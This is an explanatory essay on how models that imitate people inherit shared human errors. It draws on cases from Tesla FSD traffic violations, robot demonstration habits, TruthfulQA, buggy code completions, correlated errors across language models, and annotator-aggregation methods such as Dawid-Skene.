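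Later in 2023, Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from 'rules-based' approach* reported, based on Isaacson's account, that a federal safety body was studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to imitate human actions that don't strictly follow traffic rules, such as creeping at stop signs.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas with FSD engaged, covering an estimated 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, and 23 injuries. Most reports involved cars that ran red lights or entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic. The number of reports later rose to 80, according to EVMagz. NHTSA also asked Tesla for information about the system's "Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control".

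NHTSA has not announced a cause for these violations, but they don't look like copies of what most drivers do. In Bicycle Colorado's study, the red-light violation rate was 1.7%, while 44.5% of vehicles failed to stop properly at stop signs. A model that took the most common human action would stop at red lights. Several of the incidents also happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action, so the problem could be how the system handled that junction.

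Soon after the investigation began, Tesla introduced a faster driving style called Mad Max. Electrek reported that within a day people had seen cars in this mode roll past stop signs and exceed the speed limit by more than 15 mph. NHTSA contacted the company about it, according to SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* (2025). CleanTechnica's *What Tesla Full Self Driving V14 Still Can't Do* (2026) reports that as of August 2026, drivers could no longer set an exact speed and had to choose among five styles, from Mad Max to Sloth. When a company offers a fast style, speeding may come from that design decision as much as from the training data.

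NHTSA had four active investigations into Tesla's FSD and older Autopilot system in May 2026, according to Carrier Management (2026). In October, the agency began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists no crashes connected to the petition, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate.

### Speeding

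Official statistics on speeding are much better than those on stop signs. *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* gives the share of cars over the limit in free-flowing traffic in 2024. For the United States, NHTSA's *National Traffic Speeds Survey III* (2018) describes three national surveys, the last from 2015. The table uses results that NHTSA published from this series.

| Country | Type of road | Vehicles over the limit |
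|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 30 mph roads | 43% |
| Great Britain | Motorways | 44% |
| Great Britain | Single carriageways with the national speed limit | 9% |
| United States | Motorways and other limited-access roads | 68% |
| United States | Main through roads (arterials) | About 56% |
| United States | Collector roads | About 58% |

A model trained to minimise the absolute difference from each demonstrator's speed, rather than the squared difference, learns to drive at the median speed, which half the drivers exceed. It would therefore match the median driver, who keeps to the limit on all three types of British road but speeds on all three types of American road.

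A model that imitates the typical driver would leave out the most extreme speeding. Between 16% and 19% of American traffic was travelling at least 10 mph over the limit, too small a share to set the median. The model would still copy the milder speeding that most people do.

### When most people break the rule

Some people consider these shared habits sensible. In *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype*, the blogger Brad (2022) argues that rolling stops at deserted junctions are safe. At the speed Tesla allowed, the car could stop in about a foot. Many countries rarely use stop signs and rely on yield signs or roundabouts, where drivers don't have to stop if the way is clear, and Brad says these countries have better safety records than America.

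*Stop Sign Compliance* offers some support for this view. It quotes a 2000 study by Stokes and colleagues, which found that in most accidents at rural junctions with stop signs on the minor road, drivers had misjudged oncoming traffic or failed to see it, rather than ignored the sign. But this doesn't show that rolling is harmless, because a driver who stops has more time to look, as does a car whose cameras have missed a cyclist. Brad concedes that a rolling car could hit someone if its perception failed completely and the driver wasn't paying attention, but points out that this is true everywhere the system drives.

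Another objection comes from the safety analyst Philip Koopman, quoted by a commenter on Brad's post. Koopman wrote that Tesla was taking the decision to break the law away from drivers without telling them exactly what the car would do, although the drivers would be liable if it hit someone. Tesla's customers made one choice in a settings menu instead of deciding at each junction, as a human driver does.

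Where nearly everybody rolls through stop signs, a car that stops completely at an empty junction could surprise the driver behind it, so following the law could also carry a small risk. Another commenter almost always stops completely, except when the driver behind seems unlikely to stop. None of the counts of stop-sign behaviour measured the risk from stopping completely.

Whether a cyclist's rolling stop counts as an error depends on the law in force. In the US, Idaho has let cyclists treat stop signs as yield signs since 1982, and seven more states have passed similar laws since 2017. Planetizen's *Research* (2024) reports on a simulator study in which these laws did not lead to unsafe behaviour by cyclists or drivers. Cyclists are slower than cars and usually have a clearer view, so the result may not apply to rolling stops by drivers.

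Speeding is harder to call harmless. NHTSA's *Speeding* (2025) reports that 28% of fatal US crashes in 2023 were speeding-related. That category also includes racing and driving too fast for the conditions, so the figure doesn't show how risky it is to drive slightly over the limit when other drivers are doing the same.

### Robot operators of mixed skill

Robots often learn from people who control them remotely, and these operators vary in skill. Robomimic, a collection of demonstrations that Mandlekar and colleagues published in 2021, is a well-known test of how much this matters. It includes some by one skilled operator and others by six operators of mixed skill. Models trained on the mixed group's demonstrations generally succeeded less often than those trained on the skilled operator's. The difference was small for simple lifting and larger for tasks that required precision.

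In chess, a model trained on weak players outperformed them because their scattered mistakes were separate moves that a vote could discard. Robot operators also differ in how they approach an object, how fast they move and how often they correct themselves, so part of one operator's movement may not fit with the next part of another's. Developers could give more weight to the better operators if they could estimate skill.

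Remote operators also tend to work slowly, because they watch through cameras and often can't feel what the gripper touches. They share this habit, so a model that imitates them will be slow too.

Skilled demonstrators can also be hard to learn from. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (*Learning from an Imitable Teacher*, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm for a competition with five precise tasks, such as inserting letter-shaped pegs into slots with about 4 mm of clearance. The teacher was a computer program that knew the exact position of every object and almost always succeeded. The student saw only camera images and the positions of the arm's joints, and had no memory of what it had just done. The experiment involved no people, so it shows how habits in demonstrations affect a learner but not how common those habits are among human operators.

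The teacher paused for up to 25 steps to let things settle, while the student moved in bursts of 8 steps. When the student stopped in a position where the teacher had waited, the image looked like those from the teacher's waits, so the student predicted another wait and never moved again. One version of the student failed all 240 attempts at the peg task, typically because it held a correctly placed peg until time ran out. Limiting the teacher's waits to 3 steps and making it release the peg promptly removed the stalls. A human operator who pauses to check a camera could cause the same problem, even though the pause does the operator no harm.

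A second habit of the teacher's caused errors on a task with switches. The teacher always started its push 4 cm above the switch, so the student learned to push down 4 cm instead of pushing until it reached the switch. When the student began about 10 mm too high, it stopped about 11 mm too high. The team then varied the starting height between 2.5 and 7 cm, so the student had to learn where the switch was. This change, together with shorter pauses and twice as much data, raised the student's successes from 439 to 497 out of 500.

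A group of human operators would probably have started from different heights anyway. Variation between demonstrators can therefore help even when none of them makes a mistake, because it shows what they are all responding to.

### Why a learner needs to see recoveries

Removing every slip from the training data can make a driving or robot control model worse, because each action affects the next situation. If a car drifts towards the kerb, it ends up in a position that careful drivers were rarely in, so the model has few examples of what to do next. It may then make another error, which takes it even further from familiar situations. A chess program that plays one poor move, by contrast, still faces a legal position and can play well from there.

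A simple calculation shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose a model has a 1% chance at each step of drifting away from the situations its demonstrators covered:

| Length of the task | Steps off course if it recovers at once | Steps off course if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | About 1 | About 37 |
| 200 steps | About 2 | About 114 |

If a model can't recover from an error, doubling the length of the task roughly triples the number of steps it spends off course. For small error rates and short tasks, that number grows with the square of the task's length. Learning to recover can therefore matter more than making the first error slightly less likely.

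Human demonstrators unintentionally show how to recover from mistakes. A driver who drifts towards the kerb steers back, and a robot operator who misses a cup tries again. Keeping only the smoothest drives or cleanest grasps removes these corrections along with the mistakes. A grader who selects for excellent driving could do this by accident.

The teacher in the peg task made no slips. It always gripped the peg exactly where it intended, so it never demonstrated what to do with a peg held off-centre. The student usually gripped the peg a few millimetres off, and it pressed the peg down 6 to 13 mm from the slot. After training on 1,541 ordinary demonstrations, the student succeeded in 13 of 80 attempts.

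The team used several methods to add corrections to the training data without teaching the student the errors. They randomly disturbed the teacher's movements but recorded each movement as it would have been without the disturbance. They also made the teacher start some descents in the wrong place and then correct itself. They trained the student on the correction but not on the deliberate mistake.

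In a third method, the student controlled the robot until it stalled, closed the gripper on nothing or got into other trouble. The teacher then took over, and the team recorded only the teacher's part. These takeovers cover problems the student actually gets into, rather than ones that developers think of in advance and stage.

With these changes and the shorter pauses, successes out of 80 rose from 13 to 34, then 61, then 71. The amount of data cannot fully explain this, because the rise from 34 to 61 came with 6% fewer demonstrations. But the team often changed several things at once, so they could not measure how much of the gain came from recoveries alone.

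Corrections can also conflict with ordinary demonstrations. At first, the teacher began each takeover by raising the gripper 2 cm above the grasping position, but in ordinary demonstrations the teacher lowered it straight down. The student hovered between the two, which accounted for 48 of its 83 failures in one test. The team then had the teacher continue from the gripper's current height. After this change and another round of takeovers, failures in which the student never grasped the peg fell from 88 to 11 in 480 attempts.

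## Typos, misconceptions and bugs in written text

Writers can make mistakes in deciding what to say or in writing it down. One person means to write "arthritis" and types "arthirtis". Another spells the word correctly but wrongly warns that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. In the text a language model learns from, the correct spelling is far more common than the typo, so greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, will leave the typo out. The claim about knuckles appears on many pages in different words. People who don't believe it have little reason to mention it, so believers probably write a disproportionate share of the text on the subject.

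### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, tested whether language models repeat common misconceptions. They call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is likely in the text the model learned from. OpenAI's GPT-3 made a different kind of error when it gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123. Few people would have written that answer, and the model had not learned to multiply.

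The test has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, then discarded those that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right, leaving 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without trying them on the model. In the main test, the models always chose the most probable next token, so mistakes that vary from writer to writer should mostly be absent from their answers.

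The best model gave true answers to 58% of the questions, while a person with internet access and about two minutes per question answered 94% truthfully. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same design, and in one family the largest was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The theory of imitation would predict this, since a larger model fits its text better, including the superstitions in it.

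Some of the decline has more ordinary causes. Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as truthful, so a model could score well without saying anything useful, and the larger models gave more informative answers. However, larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't avoid the question. The filtering also lowered the largest GPT-3 model's score, whatever the reason for its errors. The filter is less likely to explain the decline in other model families, although models trained on similar text may fail on similar questions. The larger models did better on control questions that had the same form but involved no misconception, so the form of the questions probably didn't cause the decline.

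Later critics found a fault in the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the questions, because true and false answers look different. According to *judging by the cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A model could therefore score well by favoring such answers. The fault doesn't affect the original result for answers that models wrote themselves.

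In January 2025 the test's creators responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false answer of similar length and form. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, was probably close to the human baseline. Several generations of models have come out since. The test can hardly measure further progress, because an outside checker disagreed with its answer key on 7% of a sample of questions. The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have learned some of the answers directly.

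Size alone probably didn't cause this improvement. Lin and colleagues had recommended training on something other than imitation of web text, and developers now do a great deal of this, using people's ratings of assistants' answers and tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and programs with tests. Imitation alone therefore doesn't explain a current assistant's errors or its correct answers. The questions also concern misconceptions that somebody has already debunked, and each comes with a source, such as a Wikipedia page, that supports the true answer. Further training can then favour an answer that was already in the model's training text, as in the experiments with truthful and untruthful personas.

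### When the experts share the error

A misconception is harder to avoid when professionals share it. A standard formula for estimating kidney function, published in 2009, raised the result by 15.9% if the patient was Black. In the United States, patients can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20 or below. A Black patient whose other measurements gave 18 would have received an estimate of 20.9, and so would have had to wait until their kidney function declined further. In 2021 a task force of American kidney specialists recommended a formula that leaves race out.

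Choosing better demonstrators would not have helped a model here, because the formula was in the clinical literature itself. Omiye and colleagues, in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), asked four commercial models nine questions about race and medicine, five times each. Some of the questions came from earlier research on false beliefs among medical trainees. All four models sometimes gave answers that repeated race-based medicine.

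Before 2021, applying the racial adjustment was standard practice, so a model trained only on text from before that year would have learned it as the normal method, with few writers to contradict it. Every language model's training text ends at some date, and a study of legal questions gives a small example of the effect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without internet access. Only one model correctly answered a question that depended on a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling, which they attribute to the ruling being newer than the models' training data. If so, the other models may have been describing the law as it stood in that data. One question is too little evidence to judge how faithfully models preserve the beliefs of a period.

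### Biases in reasoning

People also share habits of reasoning that can lead to errors on any subject. In belief bias, people judge whether an argument is logically valid by whether they find its conclusion believable. In the certainty effect, they give too much weight to an outcome because it is guaranteed. Language models show similar biases, which could come from pre-training or fine-tuning.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, on each of two datasets, one made mostly of conversations and the other of language exercises. They did this three times for each combination, with different random seeds, and then measured 32 biases. To measure anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of a budget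 to allocate, either directly or after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where positive values match the human bias.

The models had more similar patterns of bias when they shared pre-training than when they shared fine-tuning data. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no grouping, sorting the models by pre-training scored 0.104, by fine-tuning data 0.028, and at random 0.014. Even grouping by pre-training was loose, but the same ranking appeared in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had tuned.

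Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pre-training plants the biases. The scores that led them to choose OLMo and T5 complicate this:

| Bias | OLMo before tuning | OLMo after | T5 before tuning | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

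Before fine-tuning, the biases hardly showed. Perhaps the models already had them but answered questions too poorly to reveal them, as Itzhak and colleagues assume in calling the bias latent. After tuning, OLMo leaned the opposite way from people on two of the three measures. A model that had simply copied a bias most writers share would lean the same way they do, so a bias can originate in pre-training without being a human bias. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as training text, so we can't conclude from the experiment that the text is the cause.

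### Completing a known bug

Programmers leave a record of their mistakes, because public code collections keep the old version of a program next to the corrected one. Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, used 16,899 mistakes in Java programs that somebody had later fixed by changing one statement, for example by replacing a wrong variable name. They gave each model the code leading up to the mistake and checked whether it continued with the bug, with the fix or with something else. A selection of the results shows how the answer depends on the model:

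| Model | Wrote the bug | Wrote the fix | Bugs per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder, 160 million parameters | 3,429 | 1,635 | 2.10 |
| PolyCoder, 2.6 billion | 3,924 | 2,096 | 1.87 |
| CodeGen, 350 million | 3,709 | 1,911 | 1.94 |
| CodeGen, 16 billion | 4,299 | 3,296 | 1.30 |
| Codex Davinci, larger than the others | 4,452 | 2,267 | 1.96 |

Jesse and colleagues tested models only at places in code where a programmer had made a simple mistake. Codex, the OpenAI model behind the programming assistant Copilot, reproduced the mistake about twice as often as it wrote the correction. Simple bugs of this kind occur about once in 1,600 lines, so the result doesn't mean that two thirds of Codex's code was wrong.

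The result is still surprising, because many of these bugs look like slips. An earlier study found more of them in large blocks of code written by a single programmer, perhaps because the programmer's attention flags. If the slips were unpredictable, a model that had never seen the program would rarely write the identical wrong statement. Apparently the surrounding code often makes both the programmer and the model more likely to write it. Codex assigned about the same probability to its buggy completions as to its correct ones.

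The bugs that Codex reproduced had also lasted longer. Programmers had typically made 265 rounds of changes before fixing them, compared with 106 for the bugs where Codex wrote the fix. They may have lasted because they also looked right to people reading the code. Alternatively, Codex may have memorised some of them, since a bug that lasts longer has more time to spread into copies of the program. Jesse and colleagues think Codex is more likely to have memorised the fixes, because programmers had fixed all the bugs before Codex's developers collected its training data.

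Larger models within a family wrote more of the known bugs and more of the fixes, and the fixes increased faster. This matches the earlier observation that a more capable learner learns both human skill and human error. Codex doesn't fit the trend, since it was much larger than CodeGen but had a worse ratio of fixes to bugs.

Codex did better when the line had a comment in ordinary English above it. The number of fixes it wrote rose from 2,267 to 5,149, while the number of bugs rose only from 4,452 to 5,329, so the two became almost equally common. But another program had written these comments from the corrected code, so they could reveal the fix. When the comments were written from the buggy code instead, Codex still improved, from about 2 bugs per fix to about 1.6, but the other models got worse. The comments therefore helped Codex partly by describing the right answer and partly in some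 other way.

All these models date from the early 2020s, and they continued a text without running the result. Current coding assistants can run a program and read the error messages, and developers train them on tasks where the program has to pass tests. This training no longer rewards a model for writing a simple, natural-looking bug if the bug makes a test fail. Bugs that no test catches could still survive it.

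### Polling several models

Taking the most common answer from several models may not correct a misconception that one of them repeats. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models, 25 times each, questions about facts, common sense, specialist knowledge and future events. They tried five ways of combining the answers, including weighting them by the models' stated confidence. None was consistently more accurate than a single answer, despite using 25 times as much computation.

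Asking one model repeatedly is like averaging one clinician's ratings over many days, which reduces the effect of bad days but preserves the clinician's opinions. The models' opinions hardly varied. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

Some of the questions were also poorly suited to voting. On 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, the individual models were right only 10% to 28% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Its creators had tested the questions on leading models and kept those the models failed, so the exam contains unusually many questions that lead models to the wrong answer, and a majority vote can't help with those. The other sets had 100 questions each and a margin of error of about eight points, so a modest gain could have gone undetected. One model rose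 from 74% to 80% on factual questions when the researchers took the majority of its 25 answers.

The Colombian law test gives the clearest numbers for a vote among different models. Manrique and colleagues gave their 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, missing about 48 questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905 and missed 29.

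Voting beat 11 of the 15 models, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that it does not help holds only in comparison with the strongest models. Identifying the best model required testing them all against an answer key. The average model scored about 0.75, and someone who didn't know which was best would have gained about ten points, on average, by polling them all instead of picking one at random.

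They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and say that the group "knows" the answer but can't extract it. If fifteen people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions, so this figure is no evidence of hidden knowledge. The 87% also needs care. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models guessing at random among the three wrong options would average 67%, and a question that only one model failed would count as 100%.

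Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a measure with a clearer baseline. They counted how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong.

| Collection of results | Models | Questions | Matching wrong answers | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

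As with human voters, this overlap defeats a vote only on questions where the favourite wrong answer is more popular than the right one.

#### Averaging estimates

Errors can cancel more easily when answers are numerical. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models for quantities that people can only estimate, and measured the errors in powers of ten. They then averaged the answers of up to 30 copies of the same model. Averaging 30 copies typically reduced the error by 1.7%. If the copies had erred in random directions on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

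Two answers from the same model had an error correlation of 0.906. By the formula for the effective number of judges, thirty such answers are equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. Answers from different models had an error correlation of 0.591, so thirty of them are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of one model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

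All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, skewing their estimates towards roughly a million. People also skew their estimates towards the middle of a range, so the models may have inherited this bias from them. The bias explained only about a sixth of the error shared by a model's answers to the same question. Most of the shared error was specific to the question, and different models still tended to miss the same questions in the same direction.

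### Why the models agree when they are wrong

Models may share these errors because they learned from the same human text, but similarities in their design could also contribute. Kim and colleagues found that wrong answers on HuggingFace matched about 8 percentage points more often when two models shared a basic architecture, and about 7 points more often when they came from the same company. Both effects are much smaller than the gap between 42% and the 13% expected from guessing. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between models from the same family and those from different families.

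Manrique and colleagues observed that strong models gave similar answers regardless of who made them, and took this as a sign of shared competence rather than shared lineage. However, they counted agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones. Two models that are each right about 90% of the time must agree on most questions, so this grouping is weak evidence of where their errors come from.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried to remove the role of knowledge by showing models 10,000 strings of random characters and telling them to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with correlations of up to 0.35. The researchers attribute this agreement to similar built-in tendencies rather than shared facts. A tendency to choose a particular letter could also come from the training text, which contains many multiple-choice tests written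 by people. Either way, the tendency probably matters most when a model has no knowledge of the answer.

#### Tempting options and bad questions

Some wrong options are also more tempting than others. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 70% of the models that fail and the others attract 15% each. Two failing models that choose independently will then pick the same wrong option 54% of the time, not far below the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on Helm. Models can therefore share a mistake because the question misleads them all, even if they didn't copy it from a common source. A vote among the models fails just as badly in either case.

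Some questions are faulty. In the Colombian test, two of the ten hardest questions referred to a document that the models had not received. Another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Such questions can explain only a small part of the errors, though, because only five of the 305 questions were answered incorrectly by all 15 models. Most errors came from questions on which the models disagreed.

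#### Wrong answer keys

When a test's answer key is wrong, every model that knows the true answer is marked wrong, and because these models all give the same answer, they appear to share an error. This matters more for better models. If the key is wrong on 3% of questions, those questions make up less than a tenth of the errors of a model marked wrong on 40% of the test, but more than a third of the errors of a model marked wrong on 8%. Two models marked wrong on 8% would show an error correlation of about 0.36 even if their genuine mistakes were independent.

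*Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a correlation of this kind among leading models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers to a prompt was better. On one set of 400 pairs, they were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the calculation above, a few wrong labels could account for much of that correlation. The paper also describes a test for label errors, in which flipping up to 10% of the labels at random hardly changed the correlation. But the test used five weaker models, each prompted in two ways, that were right only about 63% of the time, and wrong labels account for only a small part of such models' errors.

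On a second set of pairs, about the safety of answers, the three leading models matched the human labels on only 71% of pairs, and the correlation was 0.60. A few mislabelled pairs can't explain that. The models may share a mistake, or a standard of safety that differs from the labellers'. Their majority vote matched the labels on 68% of pairs, slightly less often than the average model did.

Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their answer key and flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly wrong. Removing these questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%, so wrong keys were not the main source of error in the numerical estimates. This result may not hold for tests on which models score above 90%, where few genuine errors remain.

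#### Accuracy and later training

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they differed in company and design. Wrong answer keys would produce this pattern, but so would a real convergence, in which better models lose their individual mistakes and keep the ones that almost every source repeats. Beaumaster and Schrater found a similar pattern among copies of the same model in simulated team tasks, where the models had to infer a teammate's hidden intentions. GPT-5.4-mini had an error rate of 32%, and three copies were all wrong 16% of the time. For the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, these rates were 11% and 9%, so when one copy erred, the other two usually did too.

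Training on feedback could also make assistants alike, if their developers reward the same kinds of answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested one form of this training on three small models, and the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. This suggests that feedback doesn't always produce shared errors, but it could still do so in the leading models, which receive far more of this training.

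To trace the models' errors back to people, researchers would need to know what wrong answers people give to the same questions. Lin and colleagues built their test around known human misconceptions, and Jesse and colleagues had the exact statement a programmer had written. The polls of models mostly lack this comparison, so they show that models fail together, but not how often their errors match people's.

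### Combining models with known results

Some studies have found larger benefits from combining models. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, report that pooling estimates within and across models consistently reduced error, by up to 37 percentage points. They measured error as a percentage of the true value. This kind of error has no upper limit, so a few enormous guesses can dominate the measure. Pooling can reduce the effect of those guesses without moving the typical answer much closer to the truth. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured error in powers of ten and capped it, so extreme guesses counted for less. This may explain part of the difference between the results.

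Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, had 15 models estimate the probability of events from a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. Many of the events had occurred before the models' training data ended, so a model could seem to predict something it had read about. On events that occurred after every model's training data ended, the large commercial models' lead over small ones shrank from 35.8% to 8.9%.

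Douven then used 160 older questions with known outcomes to learn how much weight to give each model. On 94 newer questions, the weighted combination was more accurate than simple averages and every individual model. A plain weighted formula did about as well as a neural network. Unlike a poll, this method requires a record of which answers were right.

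## Whether shared errors can be found in the demonstrations

Developers who have only demonstrations lack the record of right answers that Douven used to weight models. But they often know who supplied each demonstration, which a simple vote ignores. Someone who frequently disagrees with everyone else is probably less reliable than someone who rarely does. Statisticians have used this idea to develop methods that estimate people's reliability without using the right answers. These methods work well when people make different errors, but when most people share an error, the methods can give the most weight to those who make it.

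### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Medical staff make mistakes when they compile a patient's record, and often nobody knows the correct entry. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. Their model gives each observer a confusion matrix, a table with the probability of each answer for each true answer. A doctor's matrix might contain a 90% chance of recognising a cancerous mole and a 20% chance of calling a harmless one cancerous. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), the key assumption is that the observers' answers are independent once the true answer is fixed.

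*DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips that people labelled for boredom, confusion and similar states, used the algorithm in four steps:

1. Estimate the most likely correct answer to each question from everyone's answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each person's answers with these estimates to work out that person's error rates.
3. Estimate the correct answers again, this time taking the error rates into account.
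4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle or a set number of rounds is over.

In step 3, the odds of yes start out even, and each person's answer multiplies them. A "yes" from someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9. A "yes" from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by only 1.5, so five such people together multiply them by about 7.6, which is still less than 9. Someone who is right only 20% of the time is useful too, because their "yes" divides the odds by 4.

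*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested Dawid and Skene's method on twelve simulated annotators: five experts, five mediocre annotators and two adversarial ones, meaning wrong more often than right. With three annotators per item, the method was right 88.2% of the time and a majority vote 81.2%. With seven, the figures were 97.0% and 91.0%. Much of the gain came from identifying the two adversaries, since the advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points when mediocre annotators replaced them. In another simulation, *STABLEVAL* (2026) found that the method stayed accurate with up to 40% adversarial annotators, while majority voting got much worse.

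A similar method helped with real people. Laan and colleagues describe a study in which many people took the same IQ test. A majority vote among 15 of them scored about 115. Estimating each person's ability from how often they agreed with the majority, and then refining the answers and the ability estimates in turn, added two or three points. Most people in that study answered most questions correctly, so the majority was a good starting point.

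Dawid and Skene's method gained almost nothing over majority voting with the nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, whose errors overlapped heavily. It changed the score from 72.0% to 70.7%, from 77.7% to 77.6% and from 88.7% to 89.5% on three sets of questions, and left it at 92.7% on a fourth. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, so no weighting of their votes could have produced the right answer.

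### When seven of ten share a misconception

Suppose ten people answer 100 yes/no questions. Seven of them share a misconception that makes them answer 40 of the questions wrongly, and the other three don't have it. To keep the arithmetic simple, nobody makes any other mistakes, and the right answer is yes for half of those 40 questions and half of the other 60.

The majority is right on 60 questions and wrong on 40. In step 2, the algorithm compares everyone with the majority:

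| Group | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with the misconception | 60% | 100% |
| Three without it | 100% | 60% |

The estimates are the wrong way round, and further rounds don't change them, because the seven now have all the weight. A split of seven to three might have made a careful reader hesitate, but this weighting makes the wrong answer look nearly certain. Even if everyone also made a few slips, so that the seven came out at 95% instead of 100%, the odds in favour of the wrong answer on a disputed question would still be more than 200 million to one.

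Starting from different estimates is unlikely to help. *SkillAggregation* (2024) starts its version of the algorithm by giving each judge a random accuracy between 50% and 100%, which steers it away from solutions where everyone is usually wrong. The true solution, with three people always right and seven right 60% of the time, is not ruled out, but it fits the data much less well than one where the three make the errors. This is because the model treats each person's errors as independent, and forty independent errors by each of three people are far more probable than forty by each of seven.

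The answers do contain evidence of the misconception. On 40 questions, the same seven people give one answer and the same three give another, which would not happen if their errors were independent. A reader can tell from this split that there are two groups, but not which one is right. If all ten people had the misconception, the answers would not contain this split.

More opinions don't establish whether a label is right if the new judges may have the same bias. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a method which treats judges as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Suppose a label has a 50% chance of being right, and each judge endorses right labels 80% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time. Under the assumption that the judges are independent, five endorsements make the label appear 99.9% certain to be right. Now suppose there is a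 25% chance that the judges share a bias that makes them endorse this label 80% of the time even if it is wrong. Five endorsements then raise the probability that the label is right only to 80%, and five hundred would not raise it further.

Yang and colleagues' method allows for both explanations and determines when to switch from asking for more reviews to getting a fresh label or a final ruling. Where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, it reduced the expected cost of errors and checks by an average of 4.65% compared with a method that tracked correctness and bias separately. Users must specify in advance which biases might be present and how strongly each one affects each source of evidence.

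### Estimating the skill of demonstrators

Dawid and Skene's method compares people who have answered the same questions. Demonstrators often never face the same situation, since two chess games soon reach different positions. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, dealt with this by training one policy for everybody while estimating each demonstrator's expertise, e, between 0 and 1. In their method, called ILEED, a demonstrator's behaviour follows this formula when there are separate actions to choose from:

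probability of an action = e × (its probability under the good policy) + (1 − e)/(number of possible actions)

A demonstrator with expertise e = 1 follows the good policy exactly, and one with e = 0 acts at random. Without being given the good policy, training adjusts the policy and everyone's expertise together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, so a demonstrator whose actions fit the common policy gets a high e. Expertise can also vary with the situation, so the model can rely on different people for different tasks.

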